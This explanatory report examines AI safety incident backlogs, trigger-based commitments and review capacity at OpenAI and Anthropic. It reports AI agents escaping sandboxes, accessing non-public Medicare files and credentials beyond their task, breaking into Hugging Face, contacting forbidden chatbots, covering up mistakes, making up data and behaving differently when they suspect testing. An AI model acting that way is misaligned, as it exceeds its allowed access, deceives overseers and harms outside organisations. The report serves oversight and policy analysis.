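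Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, largely agreed with Robinson. In a comment quoted by the blogger Zvi, he wrote that organisational practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 can no longer prevent serious incidents. In an interview in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that the necessary level of rigour was much higher than a few months earlier.

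### Tens of thousands of incidents

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news article from 26 September 2026, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping from sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. Mills's anonymous sources did not know of any real-world harm from most of the cases, and some cases came from red-teaming, in which testers try to produce misbehaviour.

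Mills explains the number by the scale of testing. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage of bad runs can add up to tens of thousands of incidents, though only towards the upper end of her range.

| Runs | Share with an incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 7% | 21,000 |
| 2 million | 1% | 20,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.002% | 20,000 |

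At a rate of 1%, the companies would need about two million runs to reach 20,000 incidents. With a few hundred thousand runs, the rate would be much higher. The last row is also possible, because OpenAI has described a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The same backlog could therefore come from models that misbehave in one run in 14 or one in 50,000. The total shows how much work the investigators have, but readers can learn very little from it about how dangerous the models are without knowing the number of runs.

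The incidents also vary in seriousness. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox or change the sandbox's settings in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Mills notes that these tests gave the model a task it could not complete without escaping. The Russian article *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026) adds that the model was running without its usual safeguards and that Anthropic rated every case low in severity because the model changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done. In a different simulation, the model took potentially harmful actions in about half the runs. In a third of cases it suspected that it was being tested, which makes its behavior outside a test harder to predict.

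A person still has to look at an incident before anyone can call it minor. If a team has 20,000 incidents and spends half an hour on each, the review takes 10,000 hours, or about six years of work for one person. If one incident in a hundred needs a two-week investigation, those 200 cases add another nine years. A team of 30 people who did nothing else would finish in six months. If the number of runs doubled every four months and the number of incidents per run stayed the same, new incidents would by then be arriving almost three times as fast as at the start.

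Safety teams also have to find the incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company's review had been slower than he would have liked, and mentioned "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. One petabyte of plain text would fill about 500 billion pages. Only software can search that much material, and its mistakes create more work. If the software searched a billion runs and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would have 100,000 false alarms to dismiss.

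When an agent has affected somebody else's computers, the developer also has to tell the owner what happened. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about its agents' activity, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Each notice may require engineers, lawyers and somebody at the other organisation who can answer questions, so a hundred notices could easily take more time than thousands of minor sandbox cases.

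### The Medicare notification

One of these notices went to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about public spending on medicines. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it got into the system behind a Medicare statistics website and reached files that were not public.

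| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

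The discovery date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and the last date from *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, which cites *The Guardian*. The Australian government counts 84 days between the access and the email. That count mixes two time zones, because it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days.

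Almost two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI knew about the incident. The company began reviewing old training and test runs only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If it had written to Services Australia three days after the discovery, the limit some of the new state laws set for serious incidents, the notice would still have come 57 days after the access.

The remaining 30 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, but the message it eventually sent was five paragraphs long. The company did have real work to do in August, because the same review had found activity on the websites of three other Australian health and crime statistics bodies. It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

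Waiting did not make the message accurate either. Information Age quotes the email as saying OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. OpenAI's later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Both accounts say that OpenAI found no access to individual patients' records. An early notice marked as preliminary could have contained the same mistake, but it would have given Services Australia another month to examine its own system and correct the mistake.

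OpenAI sent the email to an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it also received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday. The agency's security team opened it on Friday afternoon and on Monday began checking whether the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the national officials responsible for cybersecurity and AI safety learned of the incident nine days after the email.

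Later, on 16 September, OpenAI published rules for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. According to Mother Jones, the models in these cases had covered up mistakes and made up data, among other things. The Medicare incident was not included. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". The risk of helping attackers can justify delaying publication, but not delaying a private message to the system's owner, who needs the details to repair it.

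### Whether the cause is workload or culture

Robinson blames a culture that "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He does not think his former colleagues simply had too much to do. In the essay, as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he describes them as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices.

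OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment. It releases a system, learns from what goes wrong and improves the safeguards. Robinson accepts that this worked for chatbots, whose mistakes were usually small. He argues that agents which act in the world need the kind of planning used in nuclear power stations and airports, where a second safeguard prevents an accident if one person or machine fails. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues had ever worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

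An incident on 20 September supports his point about second safeguards. A model in training contacted an outside chatbot it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security…*. A larger review team would have made little difference, because somebody had already seen the alert. Excessive workload could still have contributed to the failure if it had left nobody time to test the automatic stop beforehand.

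OpenAI rejects the criticism, saying that it does not let its models become more capable than it can manage and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had done both in the weeks before Robinson's essay appeared. In an exchange that Zvi reproduced, Miles Brundage wrote that he regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He objected to releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up releases but not learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that if going much further is now too dangerous, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage answered that he did not regret gaining real-world experience, only that the term was "giving license to sloppiness".

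Robinson's account has limits as evidence. He led the people who explained OpenAI's models to the public, and he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes. People who resign in protest are also more critical than those who stay. But whoever writes the safety report has to collect results from every team, and is well placed to see which results were late or missing.

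A comparison with Anthropic suggests that culture may not fully explain the delays. Zvi, a frequent critic of the industry, believes that Anthropic puts much more effort into its safety culture than OpenAI does, although he still considers it inadequate. Yet Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests, and the company took more than three months to find and disclose cases that dated back to April. If a company with a better culture has similar delays, the two may have a shared cause, such as the pace of development or the volume of logs. Both companies could also be overconfident, which is closer to Robinson's view of the industry.

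Better evidence would come from the companies' internal records.

| Evidence | Points to workload | Points to priorities and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps on each case | Cases wait for somebody to open them | Finished analyses wait for somebody to act |
| Order of work | Serious cases move quickly while minor ones wait | Serious cases wait too |
| Launch dates | Managers postpone a launch if tests are unfinished | The launch goes ahead anyway |
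| More reviewers | Delays become shorter | Delays hardly change |

The Medicare case fits the right-hand column better for the 30 days after the discovery. It was one of the more serious incidents because it involved a government's non-public files, and OpenAI has said it chose to wait for the full investigation. The first 54 days are less clear. Searching billions of runs is an enormous job, but OpenAI started only after another company had been attacked. A dated record of who worked on the case between 11 August and 10 September would settle much of the argument, and OpenAI could produce one without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

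The two causes also reinforce each other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight for change, but found it nearly impossible because everything was moving so fast. A team that is always preparing the next launch has no time to learn from airports. Its workload also partly reflects priorities, because the same managers decide how many runs there are and how many people review them. OpenAI's researchers spent considerably more time on safety after the Hugging Face incident, so the company could evidently find more capacity once it considered safety urgent.

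Robinson has also named missing science as a cause, separate from workload and culture. On *The Ezra Klein Show*, he said of alignment, the problem of making a model want what its developers intend, that "we don't know how." If he is right, a careful company with plenty of reviewers would find more misbehaviour and report it sooner, but it would still not know how to train a model that behaves well when nobody is watching. A sign of this would be an incident rate that stays the same after the company adds both staff and time.

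Talking Points Memo argues that it makes little difference to policy whether AI research is inherently dangerous or the teams are just reckless. That may be true for a legislator, who can demand safer results without knowing why the old ones were bad. But the cause matters to a company's board, which has to choose what to pay for. It can hire 50 reviewers or give the head of safety the power to stop a launch, and hiring reviewers will achieve little if managers ignore their findings.

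### Signs that an outsider can see

Customers, journalists and regulators rarely see a developer's internal records, but several signs of an overloaded safety team are public:

- The system card reports full scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and the company relies on staff opinions to conclude that the model is safe.
- An outside evaluator publishes no result for a new model, or a range so wide that it supports any conclusion.
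- The company does not state how many days outside testers had, or whether they tested the version that customers received.
- The victim notices an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack itself, although OpenAI's models had been leaving each other messages since May.
- Many old incidents become public within a few weeks of a major one. This suggests that nobody had been looking for them before.
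- The company corrects important facts after its first notice.
- Experienced safety staff leave. OpenAI lost its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, and dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Mint. Whatever the reasons, their successors need time to learn the work.

The number of incidents a company publishes is a poor measure of its safety by itself. Anthropic could publish its figure of 1.5% because it ran the test and counted the results, while a competitor that never looked would have nothing to report. The number of runs behind each total and the time between an incident and its discovery are more useful. A company that searches thoroughly may report more incidents at first, but it should discover them faster over time.

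## Rules that act on triggers instead of dates

An institution spends much of its response time deciding what to do, finding the money and agreeing on who is in charge, all of which it can do before a problem arrives. Under a trigger rule, people choose a measurement, a level and an action in advance, and start the action as soon as the measurement reaches the level. CISA's repair deadlines already work partly this way, since adding a flaw to the catalogue can cut the time allowed from 60 days to three. Under similar rules, which frontier developers call if-then commitments, a company must add certain safeguards if its model gains a certain dangerous ability.

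### Six decisions to make in advance

Suppose a bank lets customers confirm large transfers by phone and worries about criminals who clone customers' voices. Its phone team can handle 200 voice-cloning attempts a month. These attempts double every four months, and the bank needs six months to add a second check to its app.

| Step | What to settle | The bank's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the measure | A number that rises with the danger and that somebody can collect often | Cloned-voice attempts per month |
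| 2. Set the line | The level at which work on the response must start | 70 attempts |
| 3. Name who measures | Somebody who gains nothing from a low number | The internal auditor, every month |
| 4. Write the action | Steps that staff can follow without another meeting | Build the app check and require it for large transfers |
| 5. Grant the authority | Who may start the action, and with what money | The head of fraud, from a reserve the board has approved |
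| 6. Set an expiry date | When the rule lapses unless the board renews it | After 12 months |

Attempts are a better measure than money lost, because losses rise only after criminals have started to succeed. But staff can count only the attempts they notice, so the number could also stay low because the clones have become too good to detect. The bank could check for this by having its own testers call with cloned voices every month.

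The auditor does the counting because a sales director whose customers dislike extra checks would have a reason to undercount. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy and giving it enough resources. This officer and the chief executive also give final approval to risk assessments, and the board normally hears afterwards. This makes it clear who has to act, but the people who judge the risk also run the company that profits from taking it.

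Funding for a response can be agreed in advance. US unemployment insurance, for example, pays extra weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment reaches a set level, without a new vote in Congress. But a poorly chosen trigger can end support too early. The rule also compared unemployment with the previous two years, so after the 2008 recession states could lose the extra weeks because unemployment was no longer rising, even though it was still very high. In 2010 Congress let states compare with the previous three years instead.

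An expiry date makes somebody check whether the trigger still tracks the right thing. For example, if criminals switch from phone calls to fake video, a count of those calls could stay below the threshold for years.

### Where to put the line

The line has to be well below the dangerous level, because the measure keeps growing while people prepare the response. If the response takes L months and the measure doubles every d months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. Therefore

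trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−L/d).

With a response time of six months and a doubling time of four months, the trigger should be set at 2^(−1.5), or about 35%, of the dangerous level. For the bank, that is about 70 attempts.

| Response time | Measure doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 71% | 84% | 90% |
| 3 months | 35% | 59% | 72% |
| 6 months | 13% | 35% | 52% |
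| 12 months | 1.6% | 13% | 27% |

If a threat doubles every two months, an institution that needs a year to respond would have to start when the threat is at 1.6% of the dangerous level. It would probably have little evidence of a problem by then, and its board might reasonably refuse to spend the money. Shortening the response is usually more practical. If the bank builds the app check now and leaves it switched off, it may need only a month to turn it on and tell customers. The trigger can then rise to 168 attempts, and the bank is much less likely to annoy its customers over a threat that never grows.

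L has to include the time it takes to notice that the measure has crossed the line. A monthly count can miss a crossing for almost a month, which lowers the bank's line from 35% to about 30%. Measurement error lowers it further. ErnestScribbler's check of METR's method suggested that a time horizon could be 2.3 times as long as the published figure. To allow for that, a cautious planner would divide 35% by 2.3 and act at 15%.

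The dangerous level is often a guess. Overestimating it by a factor of two makes the response late by one doubling time, which is four months for the bank. The bank can learn its capacity by watching its phone team, but nobody can safely test how capable a model must be before it helps someone make a biological weapon.

When a measure rises in a straight line, the planner instead subtracts the rise expected during the response from the dangerous score. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points a year, so a six-month response has to start about 7.5 points below the dangerous score.

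### When growth speeds up after the line is set

Suppose the bank sets its line at 35%, and attempts then start to grow faster than every four months.

| Growth rate compared with the plan | Time from the line to the dangerous level | Level when the response is ready |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 6 months | The dangerous level |
| 1.3 times as fast | 4.6 months | 1.4 times the dangerous level |
| 1.9 times as fast | 3.2 months | 2.5 times |
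| 3 times as fast | 2 months | 8 times |

These rates come from METR's estimates of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Fraud may not speed up as much as AI research, but the example shows how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date.

A safety margin helps only if it is large enough. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A planner who had allowed for a speed-up of 1.3 times would have set the trigger at 26% of the dangerous level. If growth had then doubled in speed, the measure would still have reached about twice the dangerous level before the response was ready.

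The bank can avoid some of this by recalculating the line after every count, or by writing the rule in months, so that work starts as soon as the latest trend puts the dangerous level less than six months away. Anthropic's policy allows something similar, because the company can declare its threshold for AI-driven research met if it either observes or expects the necessary acceleration. But outsiders then have to trust a forecast, which is harder to check than a count.

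### Existing rules of this kind

Governments and companies already use several rules that change without a new law or a new decision by senior leaders, though few settle everything in advance.

| Design | What starts it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold in a developer's safety policy | A test result, or the developer's judgement | Stricter safeguards, and sometimes a halt |
| Review clause | A date | Officials report on whether the law still works |
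| Sunset clause | A date | The law lapses unless legislators renew it |
| Power to amend a technical annex | Officials' judgement | A new list or number, without a new law |
| Change plan approved in advance | The maker's own test results | The maker updates its product without a new application |
| Liu's trigger-based adjustment | Reported data on robots and working hours | Notice to workers, retraining or a competition review |

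Review and sunset clauses still depend on dates. The AI Act of 2024 requires the European Commission to assess regularly whether the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, but the Commission can conclude that they do and still leave them alone. A sunset clause is harder to ignore because the law expires unless legislators renew it, which puts the pressure on those who want to keep it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the remaining provisions lapsed in 2020 because the two chambers could not agree. Sunset clauses can therefore become a formality, or remove a rule that most legislators would have kept in some form.

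Powers to amend an annex make changes faster, but not immediate. When the Commission changes the AI Act's 10^25 training threshold, Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If the danger doubles every four months, the Commission would have to finish its proposal when the danger is at 59% of the critical level for the change to take effect in time, or at 35% if it expects an extension. Nothing triggers a requirement to use this power, so officials can let the threshold go out of date without breaking any rule.

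The US Food and Drug Administration approves some changes to medical device software before the maker has made them. The maker's application includes a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, explains how the maker will test each one and assesses the risks. For example, the plan for AI software that finds signs of a stroke on brain scans could let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners. If the retrained software still finds at least a stated share of strokes in a separate set of scans, the maker can release the update without another application.

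This suits products that change often, because the regulator examines the method once instead of every version. But a plan can cover only changes that the maker can foresee and that keep the product's intended use. No such plan would have listed a general-purpose model unexpectedly learning to break into networks.

Liu proposes triggers for reviewing the use of robots in the workplace, with a warehouse as the example. A review would start if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% within a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also start if one platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a regional market. The response could include advance notice to workers, retraining partly paid for by the firm, and a faster competition review, but Liu does not intend it to block the robots.

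Liu presents these numbers as untested illustrations. A warehouse that goes from two robots to three would far exceed the first figure, while a huge one could add hundreds and stay below it. Firms could also avoid a review by reclassifying workers' hours. He therefore wants data that outsiders can audit and thresholds that officials revise. Until firms report such data, he would use rougher signs, such as investment in robots and layoff notices, because he thinks an imperfect trigger is better than waiting until the damage is obvious.

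### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. In cybersecurity, the Critical level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

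On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity risk. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began to release the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

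The threshold evidently affected what OpenAI did, and the company acted before it was certain. "Cannot rule out" is a useful standard when tests are hard to interpret, because doubt then leads to more caution. But the break-in at Hugging Face had happened less than four weeks earlier, so OpenAI had another reason to be careful besides the test result.

It is less clear whether OpenAI did what its framework required. Under the 2025 text, the company was to halt work until it had specified suitable safeguards, but in August it stopped only the work that fell short of its stricter controls. That may have been enough if the controls were good. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because OpenAI defined the level, tested the model and decided that its safeguards were adequate.

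A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how much depends on those safeguards. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

OpenAI could also have used the High level as its signal to prepare for Critical. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, less than seven months before it classed Astra as Critical. A safeguard that takes seven months or more to build would have been late even if work had started that day.

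### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capability grew faster than it could add safeguards.

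The policy led Anthropic to build the filters it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. But the policy's third version, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

Anthropic (2026) said it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests no longer showed whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before a trial can show whether the tested model crossed the threshold.

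Anthropic's other reasons concerned the action a trigger would require. The US government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and the company thought it might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. It cited a RAND report that calls the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, "currently not possible." It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

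*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports another argument from Anthropic. If declaring that a threshold has been crossed leads to a very expensive pause, a company has a strong incentive not to declare it. This problem affects any trigger whose resulting action hurts whoever does the measuring.

The policy's critics were mostly angry about trust. Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always change the policy, and that earlier versions allowed for the possibility that competitors would not follow similar rules. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi reports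 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, and in a second post he describes the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments."

Williams and Freund were also concerned at first, and they still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without becoming more open in return. Their view became more positive because they had never thought a pause likely and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

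Anthropic's reasons are convincing when applied to safeguards that no company can build alone, but they are weaker as reasons to drop the pause, which a company can carry out by itself if it is willing to give up a lot. When it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could also have kept assuming that it had, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development if it has or will soon have a model that crosses its research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. A later revision made clear that Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new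 models so that safety measures could keep up. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but customers, competitors and governments cannot plan around a decision left to its chief executive.

### How triggers fail

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard a measure can be to use. The company considers the threshold met if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and if automation is a plausible cause of much of the difference. "Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. To apply the threshold, someone has to estimate the current rate of progress, the rate without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe any more, and whether automation plausibly caused much of the difference.

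In August 2026, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by that date. On 6 November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's wider assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

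If informed people disagree about whether similar data meet a trigger, the measure is too imprecise for the threshold. Later estimates don't resolve the disagreement either, because METR's interval for the speed-up includes values above and below two. The rule could specify in advance that the upper end of the interval determines whether the trigger is met. This would sometimes start the action too early, but it would avoid arguments over the difference between 1.97 and 2.

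Zinner also shows how Anthropic's account of its own speed changed in its filings before going public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

If the true crossing was on 15 July, Anthropic declared it 118 days late, almost one doubling time at a four-month pace. The declaration may also have been early, if the expected models do not arrive. Outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic did not state which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions by saying the details could help competitors go faster, and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly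 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). A published log of the date of each measurement and decision would show the delay without revealing how the models work.

A company can also change the thresholds in its own policy. Before February 2026, Anthropic had a lower research threshold, for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks. The third version of the policy removed this threshold in the same month that Anthropic's staff judged Claude Opus 4.6 unable to replace such a researcher. The change therefore did not hide a known crossing, but models were approaching the threshold. By July Anthropic had published four more versions, and the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for both AI research and new biological and chemical weapons.

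Some of these changes may well be improvements, since a company that learns more about a danger should use better definitions. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi expects developers to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it and seems harmless, and he wants them to honour it even then. A change is most suspicious when it makes the rule easier to satisfy and comes shortly before or after a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's board has to approve every revision, but the company may publish it on the day it takes effect. If the company gave a month's notice and compared the latest measurement with both the old and new thresholds, readers could judge the reason for the change themselves.

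Even a well-chosen trigger achieves little if the action it sets off does not work. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed at the time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The company had activated these safeguards in response to a trigger and presumably believed they were working. OpenAI's automatic stop also failed in September, after a person had already seen the alert.

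Anthropic prepared at least one action before it was needed. Its policy requires internal testers who are better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says Anthropic met this goal for its biological weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule and five weeks before the company declared the threshold met. But on 10 November Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the threshold as a whole, so the rule was incomplete, because some consequences still had to be worked out after the trigger.

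The bank can find such problems with a drill. The head of fraud orders the app check for a single branch without warning the phone team. The auditor records how long it takes, which customers cannot use the app, and whether the reserve covers the first invoice. If the drill suggests that the full response would take eight months instead of six, the bank has to lower the line from 35% to 25% of the dangerous level, or from 70 attempts a month to 50.

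## Adding review capacity and sorting the work

A trigger can start a response on time, but there may be too few people to examine the cases. A manager can re-sort an overloaded team's queue within days. Borrowing people from other departments is almost as fast if they already know the work, while hiring takes months. AI tools can also do some of the checking, though they make mistakes of their own.

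### Triage with a random check

Triage works best when a few cases matter far more than the rest. This is true of software flaws. CISA found that about 60% of one agency's flaws could wait for the next upgrade. The team ranks its cases, handles the most important ones and defers the rest. It should record each deferral with a reason and a review date, and tell anyone who is waiting. Otherwise, cases that nobody has properly examined may appear in the records as finished.

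The ranking may also be wrong. Suppose a developer's safety team receives 1,000 flagged agent runs a month and can examine 200. It puts runs from hacking tests first, because it expects the worst behaviour there. It examines the top 140 and spends its remaining time on 60 runs picked at random from the 860 it deferred.

| Group | Runs | Examined | Serious incidents found | Estimated serious incidents |
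|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 140 | 140 | 40 | 40 |
| Deferred | 860 | 60 | 3 | 43 |

Without the random sample, the team would have known of only 40 serious incidents, all near the top of its list, and would have concluded that the ranking worked. The sample suggests that the ranking caught only about half of the serious incidents. A ranking like this could have missed OpenAI's Medicare incident, because it began with an ordinary research question.

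Three incidents in a sample of 60 give only a rough estimate, so the deferred runs could contain from about 9 to 120 serious incidents. The team can already look at what the three have in common and change its ranking. If the sample had contained none, there could still have been up to about 40 among the deferred runs. Three samples in a row without incidents would lower that limit to about 14 a month, provided the runs had not changed in the meantime. Random sampling also has a drawback, because the 60 runs just below the cut-off would probably have contained more incidents than 60 random ones.

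The sample also has to cover all the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A review after the test can improve the next ranking, but it comes too late to stop an agent that has already entered someone else's network.

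Even perfect triage only delays a shortage of review capacity. The team in the example has about 83 serious incidents a month and 140 places for ranked cases. If incidents double every four months, the serious ones alone will fill those places in three months.

### Reserve staff and new recruits

In many British towns, fire services train people with other jobs, such as plumbers, to respond to emergencies when called. An institution can do the same by training staff in other departments, agreeing with their managers when it may call on them, and deciding what has to happen before they return to their usual work.

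A reserve is most useful after a single large incident. A team that receives 80 cases a month and can close 100 has room for 20 extra, so it would need 15 months to clear a sudden backlog of 300. Five trained reservists who together close another 50 cases a month would cut this to just over four months. Training each of them for two days a quarter takes 40 working days a year in total. A reserve helps much less against steady growth. When the load doubles every four months, 50% more capacity delays saturation by only 2.3 months.

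Anthropic moved people on a much larger scale in 2026. In early April, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic disclosed this on 31 August.

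The engineers and researchers reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default, and retired old infrastructure. Anthropic's account lists these changes but doesn't measure their effect or give the cost of delaying products. It shows that a company can reassign many people quickly if its leaders are willing to stop other work.

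However, the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in an outside firm's test environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to them. The extra engineers had strengthened the systems that managers were worried about, and nobody had asked them to look at outside evaluations. A random check like the one described above might have led some of them to do so.

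Hiring increases review capacity in the long term, but it can reduce it at first. The computer scientist Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because experienced staff have to stop their own work to teach the newcomers.

Suppose ten experienced reviewers close 100 cases a month and the team hires five more. For three months, each recruit closes nothing and takes up half of one experienced reviewer's time. Capacity falls to 75 cases a month, then rises to 150. The team makes up the lost cases four and a half months after the recruits arrive. If it received 80 cases a month at the start and the load doubled every four months, it would be receiving 174 a month by then. The manager would have done better to hire before the team was busy, when the experienced reviewers had time to teach.

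### Public evaluators

A hospital or a bank can't realistically test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, however it arranges its staff, but a public body can do this once for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the equivalent US agency's budget at $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of the UK institute's.

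The institute can answer narrow questions quickly. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it may have had access before the announcement. It had an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days.

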